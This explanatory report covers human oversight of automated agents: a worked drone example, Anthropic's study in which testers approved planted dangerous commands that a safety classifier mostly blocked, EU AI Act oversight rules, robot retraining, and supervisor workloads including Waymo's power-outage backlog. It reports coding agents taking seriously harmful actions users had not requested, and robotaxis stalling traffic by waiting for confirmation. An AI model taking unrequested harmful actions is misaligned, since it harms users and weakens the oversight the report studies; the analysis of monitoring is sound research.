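Manual spells can also increase losses in the drone example. Suppose one contact arrives each minute, the commander checks every result, and a ten-minute manual spell raises the commander's detection rate from 35% to 62% for the next 40 minutes. With a healthy drone, the spell loses 47 units more than continuing to check, while the better checking afterwards saves only about 22. The spell reduces total losses once the drone's error rate exceeds about 3.5%. A team with a healthy drone therefore needs another reason for manual spells, such as maintaining the commander's skill. The experiments do not show whether practising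 on recorded contacts would also make people more watchful of the live drone.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

In the simulator studies, people watched gauges while doing something else. A coding agent in manual mode instead stops repeatedly for the user's approval. Users have to respond, but they may not read what they approve.

Anthropic tested this in a study published in its August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

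Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier that screens actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change as sessions went on.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
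| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. The testers did worst on the 116 commands the classifier missed, refusing just those six (5%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Some harmful commands were probably hard for both to detect.

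If the commander's detection rate fell to 5%, the checking rule would make checking the drone worthwhile only above a 20% error rate, and a person should take over well before the error rate gets that high. In a hypothetical case for the coding agent, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds reading each prompt. A 13.6% detection rate then means about ten hours of reading for every danger caught, and a 5% rate means almost 28 hours. This could still be worthwhile if a single mistake would delete a company's data, but a check that takes less human time would be better.

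Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users no longer needed to approve everything. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm their work, and real users might be more careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and harmful commands in real work can be harder to recognise. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side blocked, and blocking them takes up time.

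Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions from consenting accounts that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Another model graded how harmful each action was and whether the user had asked for it. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and the figures exclude sessions that were not flagged.

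Many users had already set up their agents to prompt them less. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For 43% of users, the rule covered a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do nearly anything. Their settings still listed manual approval, but the agent could do much of its work without it.

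Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. These rates don't measure how well users catch errors, since a user may turn down a sound plan out of preference, and most single commands are probably harmless. Still, the gap suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to a long series of small ones. A commander could therefore review the drone's search plan for the night and a sample of its classifications, instead of pressing a button for every contact. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

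Someone has to keep testing an automated monitor on known cases, just as the team keeps checking a good drone, because users may not notice when the monitor gets worse. If the classifier's detection rate fell from 89% to 50%, its users would see no more prompts than before, and probably fewer.

A team could also use the vendor's method to measure how well its own monitors catch errors. The commander's software could occasionally show a recorded contact with a wrong classification and note whether the commander objects. Twenty such tests would estimate the detection rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the true rate is 70%. The software must label each test immediately afterwards, so that nobody acts on an invented threat. The team could also use the results to decide when the commander needs a period of manual work, since the group in the 1996 experiment that received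 one only if it was needed benefited about as much as the group that always did.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee *high-risk* AI systems while they are in use, however reliable the systems are. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

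The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed these dates because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The standards will set out how companies can comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, and a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to have met the law. Companies that supply or use AI already have a lighter duty to take steps to support their staff's understanding of it.

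The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced
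- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Like the checking rule, it calls for more oversight when the stakes are higher, but it sets no error rate below which oversight may stop, no share of results to check and no detection rate. A provider could supply a clear display and a stop button, and the overseer might still catch only one error in seven. Whether that would count as effective oversight depends on the standards and the courts.

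When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before the organisation using the system acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

If two checkers each catch 70% of wrong identifications and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. If each catches 13.6%, together they catch only 25%. Real checkers probably miss some of the same difficult cases, which would lower both combined figures. With the drone's costs, a second check by a monitor who catches 70% of errors would be worthwhile only when the error rate exceeded 4.8%. The legal requirement also applies below that rate, and wrongly identifying a person can do harm that a cost per error does not capture well.

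The provider designs the means of oversight, but the organisation that uses the system has to provide the overseers. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) requires the organisation to give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The complacency experiments suggest that this support should include time for monitoring, because people monitored well when they had no other tasks.

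Many robots will come under different rules because the 2026 regulation moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to the EU's machinery rules. The drone in the running example falls outside Article 14 because the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A similar drone could fall under Article 14 if its provider intended it to protect the safe operation of a civilian power station.

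## Training an agent and returning it to independent work

A person who has taken over from a failing drone needs a way to decide when to hand the work back. Handing it back too early repeats the failure, while waiting too long loses 5 units on every contact that the person classifies in place of a healthy drone. How much evidence the team needs depends on why it expects the drone to have recovered.

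### Why the agent has recovered

If fog caused the drone's errors, its record from clear days applies again once the fog lifts, because the drone itself has not changed. The team only has to confirm that fog was the cause and has gone. If somebody wipes mud off the lens, the old record applies only if the mud was the whole problem, so the team should check some new results, preferably on the sort of contact the drone had been getting wrong. Retraining the drone, for example on a new type of vehicle, makes it in effect a different drone, so its old record is weak evidence even about vehicles it used to classify well.

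A drone with a 2% error rate is 1.09 times as likely to give a correct result as one with a 10% rate, so each correct result multiplies the odds that the drone has recovered by 1.09. Suppose the team wants to be 99% sure that the error rate is back to 2%. The starting confidence in each row is invented.

| What happened | Confidence before any check | Correct results in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
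| The fog lifted | 98% | 9 |
| Somebody wiped the lens | 90% | 29 |
| The team retrained the drone | 50% | 54 |

The last figure is too low, because the calculation assumes an error rate of either 2% or 10%, and retraining could leave it anywhere.

### Learning from a person's corrections

Most studies of the training mode in operation use robot arms and repeat the same cycle. The robot works until a person takes over, the system records what the person does, and the researchers retrain the robot on the recordings so that it should need less help in the next round. A robot that has only copied demonstrations makes small errors that add up until it reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The person's corrections supply examples from those situations.

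In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked which robots in a large fleet should get limited help. Their best method ranks the robots at every step. Stuck robots, such as those that have fallen over, come first. Robots whose software is uncertain come second, which the system detects by comparing several versions of the same network, and robots at risk of getting stuck come third. A helper stays with a robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching. Early on, however, the method leaves stuck robots where they are, because resetting them produces no training data, unlike steering a working robot.

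The researchers simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on three tasks, such as walking on two legs. They measured the *return on human effort*, which is roughly the number of completed tasks divided by the time supervisors spent helping. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, but the supervisors were trained programs rather than people. The advantage was small when two people helped four real robot arms push blocks. People choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot that learns from them can look uncertain when it needs no help.

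*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that also learns when to call a person. The researchers tested it on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, starting with 50 demonstrations of each task, followed by three rounds of 100 attempts per task. In the first round, people watched every attempt. In later rounds, software predicted what the robot's cameras would see next and called a person if the prediction resembled the moments before earlier interventions or was unlike anything the robot had encountered. The robots' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real tasks. With people helping on request, success exceeded 95% in both.

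The alarm for unfamiliar situations becomes less sensitive as people intervene less. According to the fitted curve, it flags anything stranger than about 78% of known situations when people do nearly all the work, and anything stranger than about 94% when the robot does. This design treats fewer interventions as a sign that the robot has improved. But people also intervene less when their attention slips, and the alarm would then become less sensitive at the wrong time.

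*Q-OIL* (2026), an analysis of how people correct robot arms, found that people step in when progress stalls. A drone that mistakes a hostile vehicle for a civilian one carries on smoothly, so nobody steps in and the system records no correction to learn from. The drone's training examples therefore have to come from checked classifications.

### Newer methods and their limits

Later systems need less watching. ARMADA, by Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), requests human help when a robot's camera images differ too much from every demonstration. If the robot has knocked something over, it returns to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, and then the work continues. Over three rounds on four tasks, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an older method that needed full-time watching. The success rate rose by an average of 25.9 points. Each round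 had only 30 test trials per task, and every trial in a round started from the same arrangement of objects.

Some failures persisted because the robot could not see well enough how a mug was turned or how deeply its gripper had reached. More corrections to its movements would not have fixed these failures.

Robots can also learn from their own successes and failures. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots practise eight tasks for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total. The average score reached 0.95. On the four longest tasks, such as making tea, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91. A method that learned only from successful attempts reached 0.73, but it started from a weaker version that scored 0.68. The scores for long tasks are averages over steps, with half marks for a flawed step. A robot with an independent 0.91 chance of succeeding at each step would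 complete a six-step task only 57% of the time.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) reports that a similar mixture of corrections and practice roughly halved failures on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, although people still had to judge results, intervene and reset the scene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots that share what they learn without additional expert corrections.

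Retraining can also make an agent worse. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods given the same amount of new data. One that copied people's corrections directly lowered a robot's success at plugging in a phone charger from 90% to 58%, and it needed about three times as much data to reach 97%. But people's corrections are inconsistent, and in this task they varied about three times as much for some of the arm's joints as for others. BEE keeps the robot close to the corrections where people are consistent and lets it work out its own movements elsewhere. It averaged 91% success across four tasks, compared with 58% for the method that copied corrections directly.

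An agent may also learn too narrow a lesson from a correction. According to *OopsieRecover* (2026), existing methods need enough examples from similar situations before they apply a correction to a new one. The paper's system proposes reasons for each correction and keeps those that fit all the corrections so far.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained exploring robots to ask only when past experience suggested that help would be useful. The robots explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. They got better at deciding when to ask, which is a different skill from navigating alone, so fewer requests for help do not prove that a robot has become more reliable.

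### Swapping roles

In all these systems the person teaches by correcting, whereas in *cross-training*, which human teams also use, the members swap jobs. Julie Shah of MIT told MIT News that this gives people a better idea of how their role and their partner's affect each other. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a person and a robot doing assembly work. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the two switched roles repeatedly, and the robot learned which sequence of actions would complete the task the way its partner preferred.

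An earlier report on the work, *Human-robot cross-training* by Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), describes experiments with 36 people. Teams that cross-trained performed significantly better than teams whose robots used standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards. People also trusted the cross-trained robot more and rated its performance higher.

The robot learned to fit in with a partner, which is different from recovering a lost skill. For the drone, a swap might mainly benefit the commander. An hour spent classifying vehicles from the drone's images would show the commander which ones are hard to tell apart, and so which results to check. The commander's answers could also serve as training examples, once somebody has removed the 4% that are wrong.

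### How many correct results are enough

The simplest test of recovery requires a run of results with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5% error rate, the chance of 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a run of 59 supports an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 2% requires a run of 149. The required length is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

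BEE scored 100% on the phone charger, with no failures in 60 trials. That supports a failure rate below 5% but not one below 2%.

Tests like this reject many good agents. A drone with a true error rate of 2% passes the 59-contact test about 30% of the time and the 149-contact test about 5% of the time. Repeating the test until the drone passes does not solve this, because a drone with a 5% error rate would have a 14% chance of passing the 59-contact test within three attempts. The team can set a lower standard, since the drone only has to beat the 7% error rate at which a person should take over. Meeting that standard takes 42 correct results in a row, but the drone with a 2% error rate still fails more than half the time.

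A better test tolerates some errors and stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such *sequential tests* in the 1940s. The team could test the drone with a counter that starts at 35. Each correct result lowers the counter by 1 and each error raises it by 19, about the same ratio as in the cumulative-sum test. The drone returns to independent work when the counter reaches 0. If the counter reaches 70, the team stops the test and looks for the cause of the errors.

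| Test | Drone with a 2% error rate passes | Drone with a 10% error rate passes | Contacts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 29 contacts | 56% | 5% | 29 |
| No more than four errors in 89 contacts | 97% | 5% | 89 |
| Counter | 97% | 5% | Average of 55 at a 2% error rate, 38 at 10% |

All three give a degraded drone the same small chance of passing, but the first fails almost half of healthy drones. The counter is as accurate as the 89-contact test and needs about 40% fewer checks when the drone is healthy. It is less decisive for drones with error rates between healthy and degraded. A drone that errs 5% of the time passes 54% of the time, and passing it does little harm because it still costs less than a person. At a 7% error rate, where it makes no difference whether the drone or a person does the work, 22% pass.

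These figures hold only if checking finds every error. If it catches only 70% of errors, 59 results with no detected errors support an error rate below about 7%, not 5%.

### Why good results may not carry over

The calculations also assume that the contacts in the test resemble those the drone will classify on its own. In the earlier example, the healthy drone misclassified 1% of nearby vehicles and 11% of distant ones. It would pass the 59-contact test 55% of the time on nearby vehicles and about once in 1,000 attempts on distant ones. Testing near and distant vehicles separately, by day and at dusk, would take four runs of 59, or 236 contacts. The team could use recorded images of difficult contacts instead of waiting for them to appear.

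Varied experience during training should help too. In one ARMADA experiment, three robots that learned to fold towels in three differently arranged scenes adapted faster to a fourth scene than a single robot trained in one scene. The three robots also collected more than twice as many corrections in the same time, so the variety may not explain the whole difference.

Close supervision can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Sirius-Fleet's success rate of more than 95% measures the robots and their human helpers together. A person who corrects an early mistake also prevents the later ones it would have caused. For example, if the commander corrects the drone's label for one vehicle, the drone doesn't go on to follow the wrong one. Liu and colleagues rightly measured unaided success separately, and that is the figure to use when deciding whether an agent can work independently.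 In a live trial, the commander can stay ready to step in but should count every intervention as a failure.

An agent that keeps learning may never build up a track record. Wang and colleagues sent their robots new software after every 50 training steps, so an hour's results mix many versions. To test an agent for independent work, the team has to stop updating it, test that version and then use that same version. After the agent passes, the switching rules still apply, and the commander's trust may take longer to recover than the drone did.

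### When a better agent makes the team worse

Retraining can lower an agent's error rate and still harm the team if it introduces errors where people have learned to rely on the agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor learns that the software is dependable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts those wrong predictions.

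They tested the effect with a game in which online workers judged 150 objects with an AI assistant that was initially right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents when they accepted a right answer and lost 16 when they accepted a wrong one. They could instead work out the answer for certain, which earned nothing. Always accepting would also have earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

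Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, leaving the assistant to fail only on small blue squares, the workers earned more. When it introduced errors on other objects, they earned less than people whose assistant had not improved. Their results stabilised again as they learned the new pattern of errors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that in medicine this period of relearning could endanger patients.

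The same thing can happen with the drone. Before retraining, the commander checks only distant vehicles and catches 70% of the errors there, so 100 contacts cost 133 units. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate on distant vehicles to 1% but raises it to 7% on nearby lorries, which also make up a tenth of contacts. The drone's overall error rate then falls from 2% to 1.6%.

| Situation | Cost of 100 contacts |
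|---|---|
| Before the update, checking distant vehicles | 133 |
| After the update, still checking distant vehicles | 163 |
| After the update, checking nearby lorries instead | 121 |

Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new. The new versions performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Two versions trained on more similar data would probably agree more often. A high score gives little reassurance about a very accurate agent, though, because it would score high even if all its errors were new. The updated drone, for example, could not score below 98.4%.

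One remedy is to make new errors more costly during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ preserves more of what users already know. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that aiming for high compatibility could make the new version noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience, and the gains varied widely between users.

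Telling people about the update also helps, although a bare announcement may not be enough. The commander, for example, would not learn from it to start checking lorries. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and other work in which simply announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures.

The team can find that out before the update goes live by running both versions on recorded contacts and reviewing those on which they disagree. The versions can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which in this example is at most 36 contacts in 1,000. Those contacts would include most or all of the new version's roughly 16 errors, about seven of which would be on lorries. The commander could then move the checks from distant vehicles to lorries on the first day.

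## One person supervising many agents

A drone that works well alone leaves its commander free most of the time to supervise other drones. Management by exception is attractive largely because it lets one person supervise many agents, as long as few of them need help at the same time.

### Estimating the number of agents

An agent's *neglect time* is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to understand the agent's situation, decide what it should do and tell it. Neglect time depends on the agent's abilities and its surroundings. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003), 32 students guided simulated robots while doing other work. A robot under joystick control was useless after about half a second of neglect, because it stopped when the student let go. Robots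 that followed a list of waypoints kept working for longer, but their performance fell with longer neglect and in more cluttered surroundings.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 15 minutes, so the drone takes up a fifth of the commander's time. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, point out that such shares cannot add up to more than 1 if a person deals with one robot at a time. For a team of identical agents, this means that

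number of agents × interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time) ≤ 1

Rearranging it gives the standard estimate of the largest team one person can serve:

number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The commander can therefore supervise 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 drones, attending to the other four while the first works alone. If degradation halves the neglect time to 6 minutes, the estimate drops to 3 drones. Five drones would then need 100 minutes of the commander's attention every hour.

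### Waiting and lost context

The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need help one after another, at perfectly spaced intervals, whereas real requests can overlap. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution, in which short times are more common than long ones).

| Drones | Average wait for attention | Share of time the commander is busy | Drones working alone at any moment, on average |
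|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 minutes | 55% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 minutes | 69% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 minutes | 80% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 5.4 minutes | 88% | 3.5 |

With five drones, each request waits almost 4 minutes, even though the commander is idle a fifth of the time. The fifth drone adds the equivalent of less than half a working drone to the team.

Switching between agents also takes time. A commander who returns to a drone after 15 minutes has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that adds 1 minute to each interaction, the estimate falls from 5 drones to 4. The random checks used to track each drone's reliability also take attention.

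Some researchers allow for delays by adding waiting time to interaction time in the formula, so a 3-minute wait would reduce the estimate to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula with and without waiting time. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", and any robots still inside were lost. The number of objects collected rose until teams had six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six.

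The simple formula gave an answer in that range only when the researchers measured the times in teams of six or eight. In small teams, people had time to spare and kept correcting their robots' routes, which made neglect times look short. The version with waiting time gave more consistent answers, but they were too low. Neither formula can reliably predict the right team size from a trial with two robots, because people treat each agent differently when they supervise more of them. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

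### What people do when they have too many robots

In the 2007 article that van Diggelen and colleagues drew on, Goodrich and colleagues report four experiments, each on a different difficulty of supervising robots. The experiments involved 80 people in total.

In one experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either steered it directly or set waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck, and people who used waypoints took significantly longer to notice that it had stopped. This difference disappeared when an alarm and a flashing icon alerted them. The delays were at most about three seconds on average, but the arithmetic was on the same screen as the robot, and a commander working in another room could take far longer to notice. The alarm worked only because the software could tell that the robot had stopped.

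In another experiment, 23 people guided three robots to a series of goals. In the most complex mazes, people whose robots needed frequent instructions did better than the researchers' model predicted. They had stopped trying to give every robot a goal and instead spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals far from any robot, a strategy the researchers call a "zone defense". So the upper limit holds only while people keep serving each agent in turn. Overloaded people may serve more agents by giving up part of the job, and a commander who did this with drones would leave parts of the perimeter unwatched.

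Eleven people then led three robots in a game of tag, in which two robots had to corner each opponent together. Occasionally the people had to play Tetris, during which they could not see or direct their robots. Teams tended to finish sooner when people could change a robot's behaviour and when robots could also change it themselves, for example by following an opponent they had met or freeing themselves when stuck. A command that moved the whole team at once was less successful. Few people used it when the robots stopped at their destination, but more did when the robots then found something to do. These results are suggestive at best, because there were so few participants and several features changed between versions.

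In the last experiment, 30 people chose routes so that three robots would reach their targets at coordinated times. A map that let people redraw individual routes made the work harder and led to riskier plans than displays of arrival times or total risk. The map was quicker only when some areas were off limits. With several agents, adjusting the plan's overall timing and risk can therefore be better than directing each agent.

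Extra autonomy can also increase what people miss. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, had 30 pairs of people search a simulated disaster site with 24 robots. Half of the pairs set the robots' routes by hand. They gave about eight robots only one set of waypoints and about four robots none. The other pairs had robots that planned their own routes and covered more ground than two people could watch. These pairs found more victims, 15.9 on average compared with 12.3, but they also failed more often to mark victims who had appeared in a robot's camera view, about 70 times per search compared with 43.

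### When one event affects every agent

All these estimates treat the agents' problems as unrelated. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each needs 2 minutes of help an hour. Together they take 40 minutes, which leaves 20 to spare. If one event triples their requests, they need 120 minutes of help every hour. The backlog then grows by an hour's work each hour for as long as the event lasts and the agents keep making requests.

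If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot grow beyond 20, but the agents get less work done. If each request takes 2 minutes to answer, about half the agents would be idle at any time, and each request would wait about 18 minutes.

Fog, a faulty software update or a lost network connection can cause such a surge. The risk doesn't show in the average of 40 minutes an hour, because agents that all fail together can need the same amount of help over a year as agents with unrelated faults.

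### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest public test of this arrangement. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when a car encounters something ambiguous, it can request advice from a remote assistant, and its software decides whether to follow that advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, and one hour of an assistant's time for every 34 rides.

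The ratio is rough because it counts cars that were parked or charging, and the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and the police. Waymo served six cities in February. By August it was deploying to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so both numbers in the ratio have probably changed.

An assistant supervising 43 vehicles can give each one an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. If each interaction lasted 30 seconds, the neglect time would have to be at least 21 minutes. Nobody outside Waymo can check whether its cars meet these limits, because the company does not publish how often they need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned in 2026 refused to disclose this information. Waymo also treats its official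 ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, and the other six companies' letters contain no comparable figures.

Waymo told the senator in a letter that answers take seconds on average and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. Each assistant takes a request from any car, answers it and returns to a common pool, rather than watching particular cars. This uses assistants' time efficiently, but they join every situation without having seen what led up to it. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The report does not establish whether haste or missing context caused the mistake.

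### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests spiked, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

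During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing to the state regulator. Waymo also says in the filing that a car waits until an assistant deals with its request. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the area, according to The Voice, or about two per vehicle. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

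SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists the consequences in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one response took almost an hour.

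Average demand was too low to explain the backlog. Spread evenly over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a full minute of help, 11 assistants could have kept up, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. The requests may have come in bunches or taken much longer than usual. Too few assistants may also have been free and qualified, since Waymo matches each request with somebody certified for that type. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, so we cannot tell these explanations apart.

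Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. An assistant who answers requests one by one may not see this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and waited when unsure, as their designers intended. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This caution became a hazard when hundreds of cars in the same city stopped and waited on the same afternoon.

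During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. By the March hearing, it had also increased training for hotline staff and created a system for ranking problems by urgency. It declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

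Fewer requests for confirmation should prevent a repeat of this backlog. But the company has given no error rates for crossings with and without confirmation, so the effect on safety is unclear. The update also addresses only power cuts. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could leave hundreds of cars needing confirmation for a different reason.

### Several coding agents at once

A programmer can also run several coding agents, each on its own task. If an agent works for 20 minutes and the user then needs 10 minutes to review the result and give new instructions, the user can run an estimated three agents. A user who spends only 2 minutes on this step could run 11, but would probably miss more mistakes. Shorter interactions are better under the formula, but Crandall and Cummings warn that this is not always true.

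More agents also mean more prompts to answer. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught far fewer dangerous commands once they had answered 50 or more prompts. If each agent produces ten prompts an hour, a user reaches 50 after five hours with one agent but after one hour with five. If the decline depends on the total number of prompts a person has seen, attention might fade five times sooner with five agents than with one. This is an extrapolation from individual sessions, which cannot show how many agents people can run well or how they divide their attention among them.

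Agents that run on the same model and software share its faults, so many can fail at once, as robotaxis can in a power cut. When Claude Code's quality fell in spring 2026, a user with five sessions could have had five worse agents at the same time, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. A coding agent that stops to wait for its user usually wastes only time, but a robotaxi that stops may block a road.

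### Ways to prevent or survive an overload

Ranking requests changes which agents wait, but does not shorten the work. If 20 agents need 120 minutes of help an hour, one person can provide at most half of it. The order still affects how much is lost. Suppose one stalled car loses 10 units a minute and takes 5 minutes to free, while another loses 3 units a minute and takes 1 minute. Freeing the car with the higher rate of loss first loses 68 units in total, but starting with the quick job loses 63. The ranking should therefore use the loss per minute of delay divided by the time the job takes. It should also count any other vehicles that a stalled car is blocking, and a car in front of an ambulance would be ranked first.

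If an agent has a safe default action, its supervisor doesn't have to answer immediately. Aurora (2026), for example, requires its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no assistant responds. But an action that is safe for one agent can be harmful when many take it at once. Hundreds of cars stopping at junctions can hold up the fire service, and if all of a base's drones return home in fog, nobody is watching the perimeter. Designers should test a default with the whole fleet using it at the same time.

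Spare staff can handle a surge if they are available quickly. During the event, the 20 agents would take up all of two people's time, so realistically they would need three people, two of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. With a shared pool, fewer spare staff are needed when an event affects only some of the agents. If five people together supervise 100 agents and requests triple for 20 of them, the work totals 280 minutes an hour, just within the 300 available. Pooling does not help if a software fault triples requests from all 100, because the total is then 600 minutes an hour.

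The experiment with 24 robots gives some support for sharing control. Pairs who shared all the robots found more victims than pairs who divided them up, though they also missed more victims who had appeared on camera. But the pairs chose their own arrangement, and those with self-navigating robots were more likely to share, so self-navigation may account for part of the difference.

An operator can also reduce the number of agents in service before the queue builds up. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo, by contrast, suspended its service only after cars had stalled. But withdrawing agents early can leave some passengers without transport during an emergency, when they may need it most.

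Finally, the team can cut the number of requests by letting agents decide more for themselves. During an overload, each check delays every other agent in the queue. If ten agents are waiting, one minute spent on an unnecessary confirmation adds ten agent-minutes of delay. A team could therefore set a higher threshold for requests when the queue is long, provided it keeps the checks for errors that would do serious harm.

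The best combination depends on how a waiting agent affects its surroundings. If a commander's five drones suddenly each need attention every 6 minutes instead of every 12, ranking alone would leave 40 minutes of work undone each hour. Keeping three drones in the air would fill the whole hour, and two requests arriving at once would start a queue. Keeping two would take 40 minutes and leave 20 for unexpected problems, but guards on foot would have to cover the rest of the perimeter.
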